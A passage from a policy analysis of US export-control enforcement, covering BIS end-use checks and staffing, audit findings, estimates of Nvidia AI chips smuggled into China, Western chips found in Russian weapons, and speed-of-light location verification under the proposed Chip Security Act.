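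An officer visiting a data center can't see what a server is being used for, because a server training a chatbot looks and sounds like one training a model for a missile laboratory. To tell them apart, the officer would need the customer's code or data, which the cloud company may not be able to read. Visits work much better for pumps, because a pump bolted to the floor of a fertilizer plant can't be used remotely by someone in Beijing, as a server can.

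### How many checks BIS can make

BIS completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, up from 1,509 in 2023 and 1,033 in 2013. Only 54 of the checks in 2025 took place before the goods shipped, or about one for every 560 license applications. In the other cases the buyer already had the goods, so a bad result could help an investigation or block the next sale but couldn't stop the sale being checked.

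Export control officers abroad made about 88 percent of the checks. BIS had only about a dozen of these officers for most of that year, so each averaged between two and three checks a week, often in several countries. In June 2025 BIS planned to increase the number of officers from 12 to 30, according to Axios (2025).

*FY27 BIS Budget* (Kessler, 2026) reports that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had 25 enforcement officials overseas by July 2026. Kessler asked Congress for 65. He also wanted to raise the enforcement unit's budget from $122 million to $301 million and its staff from 299 positions to 669. He told the committee that the unit should be "orders of magnitude larger", although his request would only slightly more than double its staff. The whole bureau's budget would grow from $235 million to $450 million, according to Mondaq.

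New funding for BIS hasn't always reached the people who run export controls. The agency's funding roughly doubled from 2013 to 2024, but GAO found that 104 of BIS's 182 new positions went to an office that deals with foreign technology in American supply chains. The part of BIS that handles licensing grew from 217 positions to 218, while the number of applications it processed rose by 53 percent in the decade to 2023.

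BIS last made a long-term staffing plan in 2016. GAO recommended a new one, and Commerce agreed. According to GAO, Commerce said in December 2025 that it did not plan to respond further to the report's recommendations.

More visits will help only if BIS acts on the results. It made 676 checks related to Russia or Belarus in fiscal years 2022 and 2023, and rated 544 favorable, 38 unfavorable and 94 unverified. Specialists never put 15 of the 94 unverified parties on the watch list, and added another 19 only after auditors asked. For seven checks in a sample of 157, no one could find any supporting documents, not even the trip report.

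BIS pointed out that nearly a fifth of the checks had turned up a problem or an unverifiable buyer, and took this as evidence that the checks work. The result does suggest that specialists can spot suspicious shipments. But because they choose shipments that look risky, the rate is a poor guide to the rest of the trade. The State Department, which runs a similar program for arms exports, closed slightly under a third of its cases as unfavorable in fiscal year 2025, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. The difference may reflect how the two agencies choose their cases.

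The auditors also complained that BIS checks less than 1 percent of exports. BIS reasonably replied that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or, like farm goods, of little concern. But it refused to work out how many high-risk shipments it should check, arguing that a target would push staff to rush. That argument is less persuasive because BIS already sets yearly targets for checks. The inspector general concluded that BIS has "no real ability to measure" how much the checks improve compliance.

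### Checks in China and Southeast Asia

A check in China needs the cooperation of China's Ministry of Commerce. In October 2022 BIS announced that it could put a company on the Unverified List if a foreign government blocked a check on it for 60 days, and on the Entity List after another 60 days. Post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong then rose from 62 in fiscal year 2022 to 238 in 2023, although the end of China's pandemic restrictions probably helped too. They fell to 174 in 2024, or about one for every 10,000 American shipments there.

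The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) found that 99 of the 642 checks BIS approved for China and Hong Kong over five years were still open in the case system. Nobody had made the visit for 23 of these. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but specialists hadn't submitted the results for closure, in some cases for more than two years. Managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, partly because the software can't send reminders.

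The delays mattered in at least some of these cases. BIS had left the Chinese parties in 13 unsatisfactory checks off its watch list, so if they bought American goods again, they didn't get the extra scrutiny they should have. BIS agreed to fix its procedures but objected to the finding that its enforcement in China was inadequate, because visits are only one part of it. The objection is fair, but BIS has few other ways to find out what happened to a machine in China. According to Axios, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation cited reports in March 2025 that BIS had only two inspection officers for all of China. Visits like these are part of how BIS can check the promises that Chinese buyers of H200s make about users and customers.

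Less is publicly known about checks in Southeast Asia, where much of the suspected diversion of AI chips has taken place. Megaspeed, the blacklisted Singapore company, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025. In the best-known count in the region, the seller, Nvidia, cataloged equipment containing only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI. The other 50,000 may have been in storage or at a site Nvidia didn't visit, or they may have gone to China.

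Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on December 3, 2026, that he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). His defense is that Nvidia didn't know, and a Republican senator has demanded the Commerce Department's letters to the company about Megaspeed (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Any warning in those letters would weaken that defense.

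### Weapons programs and unlisted goods

Some of the best public evidence about weapons programs comes from wreckage. South Korea recovered parts of the rocket that North Korea launched in December 2012, and UN experts found ordinary commercial electronics from several countries in the debris. Another UN panel, which monitored sanctions on Iran until 2016, reported that Iranian buyers were looking for goods just below the thresholds on control lists, as in the example of the two pumps.

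These findings support the case for a catch-all, but they also show that catch-alls failed to stop some of the sales. They can't show how often suppliers turned buyers away, because the wreckage contains only parts that were delivered. Governments also lost one of these sources when the North Korea panel closed in April 2024, after Russia vetoed its renewal.

The number of licenses a government refuses under its catch-all is not a reliable measure of success. It could rise because weapons programs are trying harder, because officials have become more cautious, or because more exporters have heard of the rule and applied. A low number could mean that exporters turn suspicious customers away themselves.

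License figures for the Entity List show how much policy can affect such counts. BIS reports that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licenses for exports to listed companies, mostly the chipmaker SMIC and Huawei, or roughly 400 every nine months. BIS granted 16 in the last nine months of 2025. The companies are very unlikely to have become dangerous enough to explain this 25-fold drop.

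### Western chips in Russian weapons

Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gave investigators far more wreckage to study. That August, the Royal United Services Institute, a British defense think tank, reported that 27 Russian weapons and military systems contained at least 450 kinds of foreign-made components, most of them from American companies. Only about 80 kinds were subject to specific American export controls. The rest were chips of the sort also used in cars and washing machines.

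The United States and its allies had by then restricted many more exports to Russia, so manufacturers could no longer legally sell these chips there. But the chips kept reaching Russia through other countries. A chipmaker may sell millions of cheap parts through distributors and never learn who bought them. In 2024 a Senate subcommittee examined AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments, and its majority staff criticized them for doing too little to oversee their distributors and trace parts found in Ukraine.

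Governments responded by telling sellers which ordinary goods to worry about. In July 2023 the United States, the European Union, Japan and Britain identified 38 types of goods that Russia was seeking for its weapons. This Common High Priority List had grown to 50 by February 2024. The items have customs codes, so a bank or a customs officer can look for them without understanding electronics.

This retreated from the idea behind the catch-all, which was meant to spare governments from listing ordinary goods, but it was probably sensible. A distributor in Istanbul can't investigate every buyer of a voltage regulator, but it can ask a new company with no website why it wants 20,000 of a part on the list.

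### How many AI chips reached China

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the low figure is right, prosecutors and journalists have already uncovered most of the smuggling. If the high figure is right, China got more AI computing power from smugglers than from legal purchases and its own factories combined.

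Epoch AI combined two estimates. The first starts with the chips that prosecutors or journalists say went missing or went to China, a total of about 282,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for allegations that may be false and for undetected smuggling.

The second adjustment matters most. If 200,000 of those chips actually reached China and investigators have detected 80 percent of the trade, the total is 250,000. If they have detected 10 percent, it is 2 million. Epoch AI considers detection rates from 10 to 80 percent plausible and puts the median at about 25 percent, partly by analogy with the detection of tax evasion and corporate fraud. Its resulting median estimate is 530,000 smuggled H100-equivalents.

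The other estimate multiplies the number of sellers in the Chinese resale market by how many chips each handles in a year, then adds an allowance for buyers who don't use these sellers. Its median is 700,000. The two results are close, but both have wide ranges.

About nine-tenths of the documented 282,000 come from two cases, neither of which has been proved in court. One is the gap in Megaspeed's inventory. The other is the March 2026 indictment of three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, over $2.5 billion worth of servers. According to the indictment, only about $510 million worth reached China.

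Other estimates are similar. In a paper described in CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025), Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024. ChinaTalk put the total through 2025 at 452,000 H100-equivalents. ChinaTalk built on Grunewald and Fist's figure, and Epoch AI borrowed much of their method for its resale estimate, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be among independent estimates.

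Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips (CNAS 2025). The listings implied a total stock of about 100,000 H100s, though Grunewald and Fist called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

There have been few convictions relative to these numbers. A plea deal in a case involving a company called Hao Global covers nearly 1,800 chips, less than 1 percent of the documented total. BIS investigations led to 65 convictions in fiscal year 2025, but those convictions included people who sent guns to Mexico and a man who filed false papers for stolen cars.

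Penalties in BIS cases rose from $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. Civil penalties made up $108 million of the 2025 total, most of it from Cadence. In February 2026 BIS announced a $252 million penalty against Applied Materials for supplying chipmaking equipment to a listed company. A few large settlements may deter other companies, but they are little evidence of how many violations BIS catches.

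### Counting sales that never happened

An exporter that refuses a doubtful order usually tells nobody, and many buyers never place one because they expect a refusal. The sales that catch-all controls prevent therefore leave almost no record, while the controls' failures turn up in wreckage and indictments. The published record may make the controls look less effective than they are. Officials can also claim to have prevented almost any number of sales, because there is little evidence to check the claim against.

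Prices can help show whether controls are working, because a buyer who could get the goods freely wouldn't pay extra to get them illegally. Economists at the Bank of Finland found that from 2021 to 2024, China's prices for restricted goods rose by about 87 percent for Russia and about 9 percent for other countries. Russia still got the goods, but considerably fewer for the same money. Smuggled AI chips in China can cost one and a half to two times the manufacturer's price, according to Epoch AI, though some of that markup may reflect a general shortage of chips.

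Another approach is to estimate what China would have bought without controls. Before 2022, China accounted for at least a fifth of Nvidia's data center sales. If it had bought a fifth of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers sold from 2022 through 2025, it would have about 4 million. Epoch AI's figures imply it has roughly half that, including smuggled chips and those it produced itself.

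This comparison is very rough, because Beijing has also held back imports and the total excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The comparison suggests that export controls as a whole have left China with much less computing power than it would otherwise have, but most of that effect probably comes from the ordinary license requirement for sending chips to China.

Researchers would need to compare similar buyers, only some of whom a rule covers, to isolate the effect of an end-use or end-user control. The November 2026 rule may allow this comparison. If chip shipments to Malaysia fall and shipments to the Philippines, which is not among the five added countries, rise by the same amount, buyers have probably just moved there. If total shipments to the region fall while demand elsewhere keeps growing, the rule is more likely to have stopped some buyers. Researchers would still have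 to work out how many of the buyers it stopped were innocent.

### Proving where a chip is

At the December hearing, Senator Tim Scott asked whether the government can trust American companies with sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight" (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Location verification would let officials rely less on that trust, because the chip itself would provide evidence of its location.

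The leading method uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key that identifies it. No signal can travel faster than about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the time the reply takes sets a limit on the distance:

maximum distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose the server is in Singapore and a chip in Johor replies in 2 milliseconds. The chip can be at most 300 kilometers away, so it isn't in China. If somebody moved it to Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, its reply would take at least 17 milliseconds.

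A slow reply proves much less, because network congestion can delay the reply from a chip that hasn't moved. Somebody has to go and check a chip that replies slowly or not at all. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, by researchers at a Georgetown University think tank, therefore recommends combining this method with physical inspections. The researchers expect the method to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, at a "feasible but non-trivial cost", but warn of significant shortcomings. IAPS's earlier *Location Verification for AI Chips* was more optimistic, estimating that a software version could cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

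Even a perfect system would establish only the chip's location. The B200s that ByteDance's subsidiary rented in Norway would have passed every test.

The Chip Security Act, which lawmakers introduced in May 2025, would require some form of verification for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). In July the Senate planned to attach it to the annual defense bill, according to a news report posted by the Office of Senator Banks, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026). Lawmakers were still negotiating in November and expected a final text in December.

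The committee's version would give Commerce up to a year to impose the requirement and let it choose the method. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, points out that "periodic" inspections would satisfy the requirement. She argues that inspections have to be random or at very short notice, as nuclear inspections are, or the company can prepare for them. Her criticism also applies to BIS's existing checks, since BIS notifies the host government or the company beforehand.

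The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

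Nvidia also worries that foreign customers won't trust a chip that reports to the US government, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that hackers could exploit the added functions. That risk depends on the design, and a chip that only answers a timed message doesn't need the ability to shut itself down or reveal a customer's data. The commercial worry is harder to dismiss, because a buyer in Riyadh may object to the tracking even if it is secure. CSET suggests that a certified third party run the system, which might reassure some of these customers.
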